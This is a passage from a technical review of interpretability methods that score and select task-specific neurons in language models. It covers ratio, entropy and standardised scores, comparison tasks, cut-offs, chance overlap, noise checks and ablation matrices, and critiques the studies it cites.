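Unlike ratios, differences depend on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activations. In a gated neuron, multiplying the up-projection row u by 10 and dividing the output column d by 10 leaves the neuron's contribution to the model unchanged, but it makes every activation, and therefore the penalised score, ten times larger. Rescaling N2 this way would raise its score with λ = 1 and the mean from 0.55 to 5.5, far ahead of N3, while its ratio would stay at 12.

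Pochinkov and Schoots divide the neuron's importance on the data they want a model to forget by its importance on the data they want it to retain. With mean absolute activation as the measure of importance, this is

ratio = A_forget / (A_retain + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero and keeps nearly inactive neurons from ranking too high. A neuron that averages 0.001 on arithmetic and 0.00001 elsewhere has a ratio of 100 without ε, but only 0.1 with ε = 0.01. The same ε lowers N2's ratio only from 12 to 10. If ε is large compared with typical activations, the ranking again favors highly active neurons. In the example, N3 moves ahead of N2 once ε exceeds 0.36, and N1 comes first once it exceeds 1.125. A sensible value therefore depends on the scale of the model's activations.

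Another approach measures the share of a neuron's total activity that falls on the target task. *SKIM* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026), a method for pruning models that call software tools, divides a neuron's mean squared activation on one category of tokens by the sum over all categories, and counts the neuron as specialised if its share reaches 60%. The categories are kinds of token within tool-calling data: context (such as tool descriptions and the user's request), decisions (such as the choice of function) and format. Most neurons were mixed, reaching 60% in no category. They made up 65.7% of the neurons in Qwen3.5-2B and 57.4% in Hammer2.1-3B, which its developers had fine-tuned for tool calling. Decision neurons made up 6.8% and 15.7% respectively. The researchers attribute Hammer's larger share of decision neurons to its fine-tuning, which seems plausible, but the two models also differ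 in other ways.

With mean absolute activations, the same approach puts 34% of N1's activity on arithmetic, 86% of N2's and 50% of N3's. When ε is zero, these shares rank neurons in the same order as ratios to the mean, because a neuron with ratio r has a share of r / (r + K − 1). Squaring the activations sharpens the contrast. If each neuron's activation had the same size on every token of a task, squaring would give shares of 36%, 99% and 55%, and only N2 would pass the 60% threshold.

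Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over tasks, without naming a target. The best-known version is Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024 to find neurons for particular languages. It first divides a neuron's firing frequency in each language by the sum over all languages, which gives proportions p_1 to p_K. The score is then

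LAPE = − Σ p_k ln p_k

The entropy is zero if the neuron fires in only one language and reaches its maximum, ln K for K languages, if it fires equally often in all of them. If we replace firing frequency with mean absolute activation, N1 scores 1.10 (almost exactly the maximum, ln 3), N3 scores 0.86 and N2 scores 0.51, so N2 is again the most selective by this measure.

Selecting neurons for a task by entropy requires two more steps. The first is to check which task the neuron responds to, because a neuron with averages of 0.05 on arithmetic, 0.60 on code and 0.05 on question answering has the same entropy as N2. The second is to exclude neurons with little activity, because a neuron that fires once in a million tokens has an entropy of zero. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) did both in a study of 21 languages. It excluded neurons whose firing frequency did not exceed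 the 95th percentile in any language, kept those with the lowest entropy, and assigned a neuron to a language only if its frequency for that language passed the 95th percentile. These filters bring back some of the preference for active neurons that a relative score removes, and N2 might well fail them in a real model.

### Accounting for variation between prompts

None of the scores so far considers how consistent a difference is. Siam and colleagues divide the difference by a standard deviation:

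score = (μ_target − μ_comparison) / (σ + ε)

The two means are the neuron's average activity over the target prompts and over the comparison prompts. The standard deviation σ covers all these prompts together, and ε is one-millionth. Suppose each task has the same number of prompts, and the standard deviations of N1, N2 and N3 within each task are 2.0, 0.1 and 0.5. Their scores for arithmetic are then 0.25, 1.98 and 1.05. N1 scores low because the difference of 0.5 between its means is small compared with its variation within a task. Without that variation, the same difference would give it a score of 2.00, slightly above N2's. Standardising therefore removes N1 because its activity is erratic, and a neuron that is always active but steady could still rank highly.

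The score also has a ceiling, because σ includes the gap between the groups as well as the variation within them. If a fraction p of the prompts comes from the target task, the score cannot exceed

1 / √(p(1 − p))

With 800 prompts from the target and 800 from each of two comparison tasks, p is one-third and the ceiling is about 2.12. N2's score is close to that. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which compares a model's activations on original and AI-written text, instead uses Cohen's d, which divides by the standard deviation within the groups. Cohen's d has no ceiling, and N2 would score 5.5. The two versions rank neurons in nearly the same order, but a fixed threshold, such as a score of 2, would mean something very different in each.

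*Atomic Literary Styling* also tests whether each difference is statistically significant, using a strict threshold because it makes 98,304 comparisons. Significance is a poor measure of selectivity because even a small difference can become significant with enough prompts. In the example, 800 arithmetic prompts and 1,600 comparison prompts would bring N1 close to this threshold (t ≈ 5.8), even though it is only 5% more active on arithmetic.

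### The comparison tasks define "specific"

Siam and colleagues used reading comprehension and everyday conversation as comparison tasks. They left mathematics and code out of each other's comparisons because they didn't want to treat either as irrelevant to the other. Earlier work suggested that the two share underlying structures and that learning one may help with the other.

This decision can move a neuron from one end of the ranking to the other. With λ = 1 and the maximum penalty, N3 scores 0.2 for arithmetic and comes last when code is among the comparison tasks. When question answering is the only comparison task, N3 scores 1.8, well ahead of N2 at 0.55 and N1 at 0.4. Both rankings are valid, because N3 distinguishes arithmetic from question answering but hardly distinguishes it from code.

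Leaving out code makes sense because Siam and colleagues wanted to shrink a mathematics model by removing its lowest-scoring neurons, and penalising activity on code could have removed neurons that mathematics also uses. But the highest-scoring neurons are specific to mathematics only in comparison with reading and conversation. Some of them may respond to symbols, numbers or step-by-step reasoning in general, and their scores don't show whether they do. A stricter comparison doesn't necessarily find more important neurons, because a task may not depend on the neurons exclusive to it.

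Closely related tasks are harder to separate. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to remove a model's ability with Python while preserving other code than to remove its ability with code while preserving general text. To separate code from general text, they also had to filter GitHub text out of the general dataset, which was about 10% code. Without this filter, code neurons would be active on the general dataset too, and would be penalized for responding to code.

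Including a closely related language in the comparison could have a large effect on a neuron's score. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 290 neurons that belonged to both Swedish and Danish, about three-quarters of the neurons they had assigned to either language. If λ = 1 and the penalty is the mean over 20 comparison languages, a neuron that averages 2.0 on Swedish and Danish and zero on the 19 others would score 1.9 for Swedish. If the penalty is the maximum, the neuron would score zero, or 2.0 if the researcher had left out Danish. Entropy allows the neuron to belong to both languages, because its entropy of 0.69 is low compared with the maximum of 3.04 for 21 languages. But entropy also depends on which languages are included. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) criticises LAPE for this and ranks neurons with a score based on activation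 statistics, which it says avoids the problem.

Another option is to merge related tasks. The image questions used by Zhao, Choenni and colleagues were labelled by country and language, with six such pairs for India. If each pair were its own group, a neuron that fired equally often on all six would have a margin of zero for each. The researchers pooled the six pairs into one group so that a neuron for India in general could score highly.

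Adding comparison tasks can lower the mean but not the maximum. Suppose we add eight tasks on which N3 averages 0.2, as it does on question answering. The mean over all ten comparison tasks falls from 1.0 to 0.36, and N3's score with λ = 1 rises from 1.0 to 1.64, although N3 is still almost as active on code as on arithmetic. With the maximum, which remains 1.8, the score stays at 0.2. A researcher who uses the mean can therefore make a shared neuron look specific by adding unrelated tasks.

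When a score subtracts the neuron's highest average activation on any comparison task, adding comparison tasks can lower the score by chance but never raise it. Each average comes from a limited number of prompts, so some will be above their true values. If a neuron is equally active on all the comparison tasks and each average has a standard error of 0.1, the largest of two averages will be about 0.06 too high on average, and the largest of twenty about 0.19 too high. An error of 0.19 would be substantial for a quiet neuron like N2. Using more prompts would reduce the error, as would replacing the maximum with the average of the two or three highest values.

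### Deleting neurons shared by all tasks

A stricter alternative to the penalty is to select neurons for each task separately and then discard those that appear in every task's set. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* did this with seven tasks and seven open models. Three tasks were multiple-choice questions about Chinese, US and Swiss law. The other four were school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA), physical common sense (PIQA) and translation (WMT19).

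The study ranked neurons by an attribution score instead of activity. Like Leng and Xiong's relevance score, it multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient, but it uses the gradient of the correct answer's probability instead of the loss and keeps the sign. The researchers averaged the scores over the training examples and kept the top 0.5% of neurons for each task, including some in the attention blocks. They then set the selected neurons to zero and measured accuracy on separate test questions.

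The number of neurons common to all seven sets varied greatly between models:

| Model | Neurons selected per task | Shared by all seven tasks | Share of each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 5.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 4,945 | 359 | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 19.6% |
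| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,570 | 2,055 | 36.9% |

If the sets were random, the chance of a given neuron appearing in all seven would be 0.005⁷, or about 8 in 10¹⁷. Even in a model with a million neurons, a single shared neuron would be extremely unlikely.

Before the researchers deleted the shared neurons from the sets, suppressing a task's neurons in Llama or Olmo usually caused accuracy to collapse on nearly all tasks, much as in the two Qwen models. The exceptions were the neurons for GSM8K in both models and those for US law in Olmo, whose suppression left the other tasks mostly intact. After the deletion, suppressing the remaining neurons lowered accuracy only on the task those neurons were selected for, in all four models. In Qwen3-8B, leaving 316 of 5,529 neurons active was enough to prevent the damage to other tasks. A useful further test would be to suppress only those 316, to see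 whether they can cause the general collapse by themselves.

The result is striking because the rule deletes so little. A neuron that appears in six of the seven sets stays in all six, and many neurons belonged to several sets. The three legal sets overlapped considerably in most models. In both Gemma models and GPT-OSS, suppressing the neurons for one legal task also tended to lower accuracy on the other two, though only weakly. The remaining neurons are therefore less task-specific than the maximum penalty would require.

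Low baseline scores weaken some of the evidence. Before any intervention, Gemma-4-E4B-it answered only 0.8% of the PIQA questions correctly, where guessing between the two options would yield 50%. The model presumably failed to give its answers in the expected form. GPT-OSS-20B started at 5.0% on MedQA and 11.2% on PIQA, and suppressing random neurons raised these scores to 23.0% and 38.9%. At such low accuracy, a small change after suppressing another task's neurons is not good evidence that the task is unaffected. The Qwen models provide a better test because they started between about 65% and 90% on every task except Swiss law.

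The size of the initial sets also matters. Suppressing a set of the top 1% of neurons brought accuracy close to zero on all tasks. With the top 0.3%, some sets, including those for Swiss law and PIQA in Qwen3-8B, affected mainly their own task without any deletion.

Other studies have applied similar rules. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads that particular abilities depend on, and filtered out a few "universal heads" that affected several tasks. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) worked within a single task, removing neurons that ranked among the most helpful for some examples and among the most harmful for others.

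Adding tasks makes the all-tasks rule more lenient, because fewer neurons will appear in every set, but it makes the maximum penalty stricter. A researcher could instead delete every neuron that appears in two or more sets. In the legal study, this would have removed any neuron common to the three legal tasks, and therefore most of the evidence for legal neurons in general.

Deletion also cannot add a neuron that the initial ranking missed. If we keep the top two of N1, N2 and N3 by mean absolute activation for each task, we select N1 and N3 every time. Deleting the shared neurons then leaves none, and we miss N2, the only one of the three that is nearly exclusive to arithmetic.

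## How the selected set changes with the data and the cut-off

Researchers rank the neurons by score and keep those above a cut-off. The choice of cut-off can change the selected set as much as the choice of score does. The prompts can too, because each neuron's average activation is computed from a limited sample of them.

### Three ways to cut a ranking

The simplest rule keeps a fixed number of neurons, but that number is a larger share of a smaller model. For example, 500 neurons are 0.14% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-2-7b and 0.51% of those in a model with 98,304. Keeping a percentage instead adjusts for model size, and most of the studies so far did this, with values from 0.5% in the legal study to 40% in *SelectInfer*.

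Both rules always select some neurons, even if no neuron differs between tasks. They also limit the overlap between two studies that use different cut-offs. If two researchers have identical rankings, but one keeps the top 1% and the other the top 5%, the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one, yet their Jaccard overlap is only 20%.

A score threshold can return an empty set, which is sometimes the right answer. The difficulty is choosing a threshold that makes sense for the scale of the scores. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, set theirs relative to the spread of all the scores and kept a neuron if

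| score − mean score | > 6 × spread

The paper describes the spread as the variance. The standard deviation would make more sense, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the left side of the rule by 10 but the variance by 100. In Llama-2-7b, the rule selected 0.14% of neurons, or about 490, for the GSM8K mathematics problems. If the spread is a standard deviation, a normal distribution would put only about two neurons in a billion past the cut-off, so a few neurons must have scores far from the rest. Because the rule uses an absolute value, some of the 490 may have unusually low scores.

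The size of the selected set varies by task. It was 0.19% of neurons for Emotion, a dataset of texts labelled with emotions, and 0.11% for Code25K, a dataset of code snippets. The Jaccard overlap between two sets of these sizes can't exceed 58%, even if every code neuron is also an emotion neuron.

### One ranking for the model or one per layer

A percentage cut-off can apply to the whole model or to each layer separately. The choice affects which neurons are selected when scores are larger in some layers than in others.

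Suppose a model has ten layers of 1,000 neurons, and no neuron truly differs between tasks. Random error gives the penalised scores a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first nine layers and 0.5 in the last, because activations there are larger. The top 1% of the whole model is 100 neurons. In the last layer, 100 neurons score above 0.64. That is 6.4 standard deviations above the mean for the other layers, so practically none of their neurons reach it. All 100 selected neurons come from the last layer, and the researcher might conclude that the model handles arithmetic there.

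Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *RACE* with a different score. For each token, they multiply a neuron's activation by how closely the direction of its output column d matches that of the whole block's output. A neuron therefore ranks highly if it reliably pushes the residual stream in the same direction as the block. In Qwen3-4B, high scores were concentrated in later layers on both code and mathematics, so a single ranking would have consisted mostly of late-layer neurons. They gave every layer the same quota instead. Activation size may follow a different pattern across layers (Yang and colleagues found extreme activations in some early layers too), but any difference in scale between layers skews a single ranking towards the layers with larger values.

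Quotas work poorly when task-specific neurons are concentrated in a few layers. Suppose the ten-layer model does have 60 arithmetic neurons, all in layer 8. Selecting ten neurons per layer would include at most ten of them and at least 90 neurons unrelated to arithmetic. Such clustering is plausible, since *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* found its task-specific neurons clustered around layers 4 and 22 of a 28-layer model. A compromise is to divide each neuron's score by the standard deviation of the scores in its layer, then rank all neurons together. In the example without any real differences, each layer would contribute about ten neurons, but a layer with several exceptional neurons could contribute more.

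### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two random sets each contain a fraction p of a model's N neurons. A neuron belongs to both with probability p², so they share about p²N neurons. Dividing by the size of one set, pN, gives the share of its members that also belong to the other:

shared members = p

The Jaccard overlap divides by the number of neurons in either set instead, which is (2p − p²)N:

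Jaccard overlap ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

When each set contains p = 40% of the neurons, two random sets share about 40% of their members and have a Jaccard overlap of about 25%. Papers call both quantities "overlap", so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is and how large the sets are. For three random sets, the number of neurons in all three divided by the number in at least one is about p² / (3 − 3p + p²).

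In RACE, Wang and colleagues measured how overlap changes with the cut-off. They selected neurons in each layer for MATH-500 (mathematics problems), MBPP+ (Python tasks) and WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), then calculated the three-way Jaccard overlap and averaged it over layers.

| Cut-off per layer | Two random sets | Three random sets | Three domains, feed-forward | Three domains, attention |
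|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 8.5% | 26.4% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.09% | 11.0% | 24.9% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.37% | 13.7% | 25.8% |

The overlap between feed-forward sets rises as the cut-off becomes more lenient, but the overlap expected by chance rises much faster. The observed overlap is about 2,500 times the chance level at a 1% cut-off and only 37 times at 10%. The neurons at the very top of the rankings are therefore the most likely to be general. The 8.5% overlap is a percentage of the neurons in all three sets combined, so the common neurons make up a larger share of each set. If no neuron is in exactly two sets, that share is about 22%, so up to a fifth of the top "mathematics" neurons would also be top neurons for both Python and Wikipedia.

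RACE scores alignment with the block's output, so these percentages don't apply to mean absolute activation. The study used mean activation as a baseline in its ablation tests but reported no overlaps for it.

The chance formulas assume that every neuron is equally likely to be selected. In the ten-layer example, two sets of 100 neurons selected from independent noise would both lie in the last layer. They would share about 10% of their members, compared with the 1% given by the formula for the whole model. A fairer baseline uses random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real sets.

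### What SelectInfer's overlap figures mean

Of the studies discussed here, only *SelectInfer* bases its overlap figures on activation size. It sums each neuron's absolute activations over tokens and selects the top 40% of neurons in each layer of Llama3.2-3B. Its tasks are question answering (PIQA), news summarisation (CNN/DailyMail) and German-to-English translation (WMT16).

The overlap of 24–26% between tasks matches chance only if it is a Jaccard overlap, and the paper's main text doesn't define the term. The paper also reports that, with 100 prompts per task and the same 40% cut-off, pairs of tasks overlapped by 68–72% and all three tasks by about 60%. It describes the two measurements in nearly the same way. A difference in definition can't explain the gap, because two sets that share 70% of their members have a Jaccard overlap of 54%, still far above 26%.

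The most likely explanation is that the researchers removed general neurons before the second comparison, though the main text doesn't mention this step. If each task's set has 100 neurons, each pair of tasks shares 70 and all three share 60, then removing those 60 leaves 40 neurons per task, of which each pair shares 10, or 25%. Changing the pairwise overlap to 68% or 72% gives 20% or 30%, and the reported figures fall within that range.

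On this reading, the 24–26% describes only the neurons left after removal. Removal also changes the overlap expected by chance. If 100 neurons are 40% of a layer, the layer has 250, and removing 60 leaves 190. Two random sets of 40 from those 190 would share about 21% of their members, so the remaining sets overlap only slightly more than chance. But they contain only 40% of the neurons the original ranking selected. The other 60% rank highly on all three tasks, whereas three random sets would have only 16% of their members in common. This is good evidence that ranking by activation size alone mostly selects always-active neurons.

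The within-task figures, 58.6% for PIQA and 69.5% for CNN/DailyMail, come from ten batches of ten prompts each. Both are well above chance on either definition, and the chance level would be even lower if the cut-off for this measurement was 30%, as a later passage implies. But they are no higher than the 68–72% between different tasks, where each set came from 100 prompts. Averages over ten prompts are noisier, which probably lowered the agreement between batches. Testing whether a task's neurons agree more within the task than across tasks would require the same number of prompts, cut-off and treatment of general neurons in both comparisons.

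### Neurons that pass by luck

Suppose a model has 98,304 neurons, none of which truly differs between arithmetic and a comparison task, and a researcher runs 100 prompts from each. If σ is the standard deviation of a neuron's activity from prompt to prompt, its average on each task has a standard error of σ / √100 = 0.1σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

√(0.1² + 0.1²) × σ ≈ 0.141σ

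In a normal distribution, one value in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 standard errors above the mean. Here, 3.09 standard errors equal 0.44 standard deviations, so about 98 neurons will appear at least that much more active on arithmetic by chance. The largest difference will probably be near 0.6 standard deviations.

Using more prompts makes these false differences smaller, but a rule that keeps a fixed percentage of neurons still selects the same number. With 800 target prompts and 1,600 comparison prompts, as in the example based on Siam and colleagues' design, about 98 neurons would have false differences above 0.13σ, and keeping the top 0.1% would still select 98 neurons.

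Noise also makes some neurons more likely to be selected than others, because the penalised score is in units of activation rather than standard deviations. N1, the always-active neuron from the earlier example, has a standard deviation of 2.0 within each task, and N2 has 0.1, so chance differences are 20 times larger for N1.

A neuron's raw average can be reliable when its penalised score isn't. With 100 prompts per task, N1's average on arithmetic is 10.0 with a standard error of 0.2, or 2% of the average. Its score with λ = 1 and the mean over two comparison tasks is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.24, or about half the score, because the penalty subtracts most of the average without reducing the noise. The penalised ranking can therefore change a great deal from one sample to another even when the ranking by raw average hardly changes.

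In practice, some neurons do differ between tasks. Suppose 1,000 of the 98,304 are truly more active on arithmetic, by 0.3σ, and the threshold is 0.44σ. About 166 of these pass, along with 97 others. A second sample of the same size would also yield about 263 neurons, but only about 28 would appear in both sets, because each of the 1,000 has only a 17% chance of passing each time. A researcher could take this 11% overlap as a sign that the method failed, even though 63% of the selected neurons are truly more active on arithmetic.

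With 400 prompts per task, a threshold of 0.22σ still selects 97 false neurons but also selects about 875 of the real ones. The sets selected from two such samples would share 79% of their neurons. Low overlap between sets can therefore mean that the samples are too small rather than that the neurons don't exist.

### Shuffled labels, split halves and held-out prompts

Shuffling the task labels gives a direct estimate of how many neurons pass by luck. Each shuffle pools the prompts from both tasks, randomly labels each one "arithmetic" or "comparison", recalculates every score and counts the neurons above the original threshold. The estimate is the average count over many shuffles. If 263 neurons pass with the true labels and an average of 98 pass with shuffled ones, about 37% of the selected set is probably noise. The test uses the model's actual activations, so it doesn't assume that they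 are normally distributed or that neurons are independent. But it only tests for a difference between the two groups of prompts, and that difference could come from the instructions around each problem.

A split-half test randomly divides each task's prompts into two halves, runs the whole selection on each half and measures the overlap between the two sets of selected neurons. This slightly underestimates how stable the selection is on the full sample, because each run uses only half the data. Bootstrap resampling, which draws new samples of the original size with replacement, overestimates stability because each resample contains about 63% of the original prompts, so any two share many of them.

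Held-out selection means selecting neurons on one set of prompts and calculating their scores on another. In the example with no true differences, the 98 selected neurons have an average difference of 0.48σ on the prompts used to select them and an expected difference of zero on new prompts. A researcher who also tries several values of λ or several cut-offs has to choose among them before using the held-out prompts.

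*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* tested the stability of its top neurons with five-fold cross-validation. The study recorded activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the last token of 30 prompts that called for recalling a fact and 30 that called for reasoning, then ranked neurons by the absolute difference in firing probability between the two groups. This measure is close to the penalised score with λ = 1, but uses how often a neuron fires instead of how strongly. A neuron counted as consistent if it kept its preference for recall or reasoning in at least four of the five folds, and the top neurons did so in all five.

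If the top neurons were chosen using all 60 prompts, as the description suggests, the five-fold check is almost impossible to fail. A typical fold leaves out 12 prompts and keeps 48. Suppose a neuron prefers recall by 3.09 standard errors over the 60 prompts, purely by chance. It would need a further deviation of about six standard deviations to lose that preference on the 48 that remain, so it would almost certainly pass all five folds.

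Noise is still unlikely to explain the study's main result. About a third of all neurons passed a strict significance test and differed by more than one standard deviation between the two groups of prompts. If activations were roughly normal and there were no true difference, fewer than one neuron in 3,000 would differ by that much. So the two groups did affect the neurons differently, but it's unclear which property of the prompts was responsible. The study describes its prompts as balanced in length, yet its examples are a six-word question, "What is the capital of France?", and a 17-word reasoning question about which continent Paris is in. Some of the other reasoning prompts are puzzles in unfamiliar languages. Cross-validation can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of length or topic, because every fold contains the same kinds of prompts.

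RACE accounts for noise in the score by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each neuron's average. The allowance shrinks as observations increase, and Wang and colleagues count each generated token as one observation. For MBPP+, 378 prompts gave 98,560 observations. But tokens in the same answer are not independent. If a neuron's score were the same on every token of an answer, there would be only 378 independent observations, and the true standard error would be about 16 times the calculated one.

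The extra tokens still improved the selection. Suppressing the top 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B reduced accuracy on MBPP+ from 82.3% to 3.2% when the researchers scored the neurons on all generated tokens, but only to 70.4% when they used just the first token of each answer. They attribute the difference to the number of observations. The content of the first token may also matter, since an answer to a programming task often opens with formatting or a stock phrase.

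### New samples, new datasets and new formats

A split-half test repeats the selection with new samples from the same dataset. Repeating the selection with another dataset for the same task, or with the same questions in another format, is a harder test, and a more informative one if the claim is about a capability.

Huang and colleagues tested how the set of neurons selected in Llama-2-7b changes with new samples from the same dataset and with different datasets. For each neuron, they estimated how much its activation raised the probability of the correct answer by varying the activation in steps from zero to its actual value and averaging the gradients. They then averaged these attribution scores over 700 to 2,400 examples per dataset. To test stability, they split each dataset in two and compared the sets selected from each half. The table shows the percentage of neurons that two sets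 share. Where the row and column name the same dataset, the figure compares its two halves. Meta Math contains mathematics problems, while IMDB and Emotion both test sentiment analysis.

| Neurons selected on | GSM8K | Meta Math | Emotion | IMDB | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96 | 92 | 40 | 42 | 15 |
| Emotion | 40 | 41 | 98 | 43 | 13 |
| Code25K | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 90 |

The exact split-half overlap for GSM8K is 96.42%, or a Jaccard overlap of 93.08%. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.14% of their members. The two other models gave similar results, with split-half overlaps from 83.6% to 98.3%. Overlap increased with the amount of data before levelling off, as in the calculation with 100 and 400 prompts.

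The results for new datasets are mixed. GSM8K and MetaMath share 92% of their neurons, but this is weak evidence that the set belongs to mathematics rather than to one dataset, because MetaMath consists largely of rewritten problems from GSM8K and another mathematics dataset. Emotion and IMDB are better candidates for an independent test of one skill, and they share only 43%, barely more than IMDB shares with GSM8K. Huang and colleagues attribute the overlap between GSM8K and Emotion to abilities that both require, such as reading comprehension. They may be right, but then little of the overlap between Emotion and IMDB would be specific to sentiment.

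A stable set doesn't show that the model can do the task. In the same study, Llama-2-7b answered 0% of the GSM8K questions correctly before any intervention. The attribution scores are based on the probability the model gives each word of the reference answer, given the words before it. A model can predict much of a worked solution's wording without being able to solve the problem.

Split-half overlap can therefore be high for neuron sets, at least with attribution scores and more than a thousand examples. The study doesn't show that this is also true of penalised activation. Its attribution scores include a few extreme values that are easy to find again, whereas the penalty removes the large, steady differences between neurons that make a ranking repeatable.

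When neurons are selected from a single prompt, rewording that prompt can change the selected set substantially. In a separate experiment on GPT-J, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 factual statements and had GPT-4o rewrite each one four times. They applied an earlier attribution method, which selected about 15 neurons per prompt, and the sets for different versions of the same statement overlapped by only 37.3%. (The study's introduction gives 27.5%, but its results section and summary table give 37.3%.) Averaging over hundreds of prompts should reduce this variation if their wording varies too. If all the prompts follow one template, averaging will not remove the template's effect, only estimate it more precisely.

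### Hallucination neurons in new domains

Two studies from 2026 tested a published set of neurons in this way. Gao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of feed-forward neurons could predict when a model would hallucinate, that is, give a false answer. All three studies used contribution scores rather than plain activation size. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) define a neuron's contribution as its activation times the length of d. They then train a classifier to distinguish false from correct answers, with an L1 penalty that forces most of its weights to zero, and select the neurons whose weights are nonzero. This method compares right and wrong answers on one dataset rather than comparing tasks.

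Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether such neurons carry over to new domains. They trained a separate classifier for each of six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code) in each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is chance). AUROC averaged 0.783 when they tested classifiers on their own domain and 0.563 on a different domain. They shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times and found that a gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). Their tests of individual classifiers are much weaker because they used only 20 shuffles each, which can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048, when the true result is counted among the possible outcomes.

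Some classifiers did work on another domain. The classifiers for law scored 0.698 on science, and those for science scored 0.722 on law. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains use structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions with several written options, while the other datasets ask for short answers, categories or yes-or-no judgements. The neurons might distinguish right from wrong choices in that format, whatever the subject.

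Poor transfer also doesn't prove that the domains use different neurons, because a classifier can fail in a new domain when the same neurons need different weights there. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, well below chance, so its scores contained information about the answers but in reverse. Determining whether the neurons differ requires comparing the sets directly.

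Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, a study of whether hallucination neurons exist as a distinct set. They used Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, and three datasets of factual questions: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web users). The model generated ten answers to each question, and the researchers kept only the questions for which all ten were correct or all ten were wrong. This gives cleaner labels but excludes questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

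In the runs compared here, the classifiers selected 10 neurons for TriviaQA, 8 for BioASQ and 4 for NQ-Open. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons (a Jaccard overlap of 28.6%), TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one (7.7%), and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Random sets of 10 and 8 neurons would share 0.0002 on average, so an overlap of four is extremely unlikely to be chance, but it is less than half of the TriviaQA set. Even resampling the same dataset gave average Jaccard overlaps of only 47% for TriviaQA, 69% for BioASQ and 45% for NQ-Open.

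The classifier probably causes much of this instability. If two neurons have nearly identical activations, an L1 penalty tends to make the classifier use only one of them, and a small change in the data can switch which one it uses. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set. When the researchers instead used an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over similar neurons, and took the same number of top neurons, at most a quarter of the original set remained.

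Different sets can therefore carry much the same information. The classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ, higher than its 0.811 on TriviaQA itself, and all six transfers between datasets were better than chance. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons are useful for prediction but don't form a unique set. Their transfer results look better than those of Vaddi and Vaddi, perhaps because all three of their datasets consist of open-ended factual questions.

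A ranking by mean absolute activation doesn't have this particular weakness. Two neurons with nearly identical activations receive nearly identical scores, so they are usually both selected or both excluded, and only neurons close to the cut-off will move in or out of the set. The overlaps of 45% to 69% are therefore poor estimates of how stable the activation method would be. The failure to find the same neurons on a second dataset is more relevant, because sampling from a single dataset could not have revealed it.

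Vaddi and Vaddi also come closest to testing the effect of prompt format. They ran every domain with prompts for a direct answer and with prompts for step-by-step reasoning. On general knowledge, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-Mini-4B and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini. Because the two sets differ so much in size, their Jaccard overlap can be at most 42% in either model. They take this as evidence that step-by-step prompts shift the signal to other neurons. However, retraining the classifiers on the same data with different random seeds gave an average Jaccard overlap of only 46.7%, so the 42% limit is not much lower than the overlap found without any change of format.

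## Testing the selected neurons by switching them off or turning them up

A penalised score is computed from activations alone, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the selected neurons for a task. To test this, researchers change the neurons' activations and measure how the model's performance changes. Most studies switch the neurons off, and a few turn them up.

### The ablation matrix

After selecting a set of neurons for each of several tasks, an experimenter ablates one set at a time and measures accuracy on every task. The results form a matrix with one row per ablated set and one column per task. If the sets are specific, the largest drops in accuracy should lie on the diagonal, where the ablated set matches the measured task. The table shows invented drops, in percentage points, for a model that scores 80% on arithmetic, 60% on code and 70% on question answering before ablation.

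| Ablated set | Arithmetic | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic neurons | 45 | 12 | 3 |
| Code neurons | 38 | 30 | 4 |
| Question-answering neurons | 20 | 6 | 9 |
| Random neurons | 18 | 5 | 2 |

Arithmetic loses 18 points even when the experimenter ablates random neurons, so it is easy to disrupt. This explains why ablating the question-answering neurons lowers the arithmetic score more than the question-answering score. After subtracting the random losses, ablating these neurons lowers arithmetic by 2 points and question answering by 7. With the same subtraction, ablating the code neurons lowers arithmetic by 20 points and code by 25, so the code set is barely specific to code.

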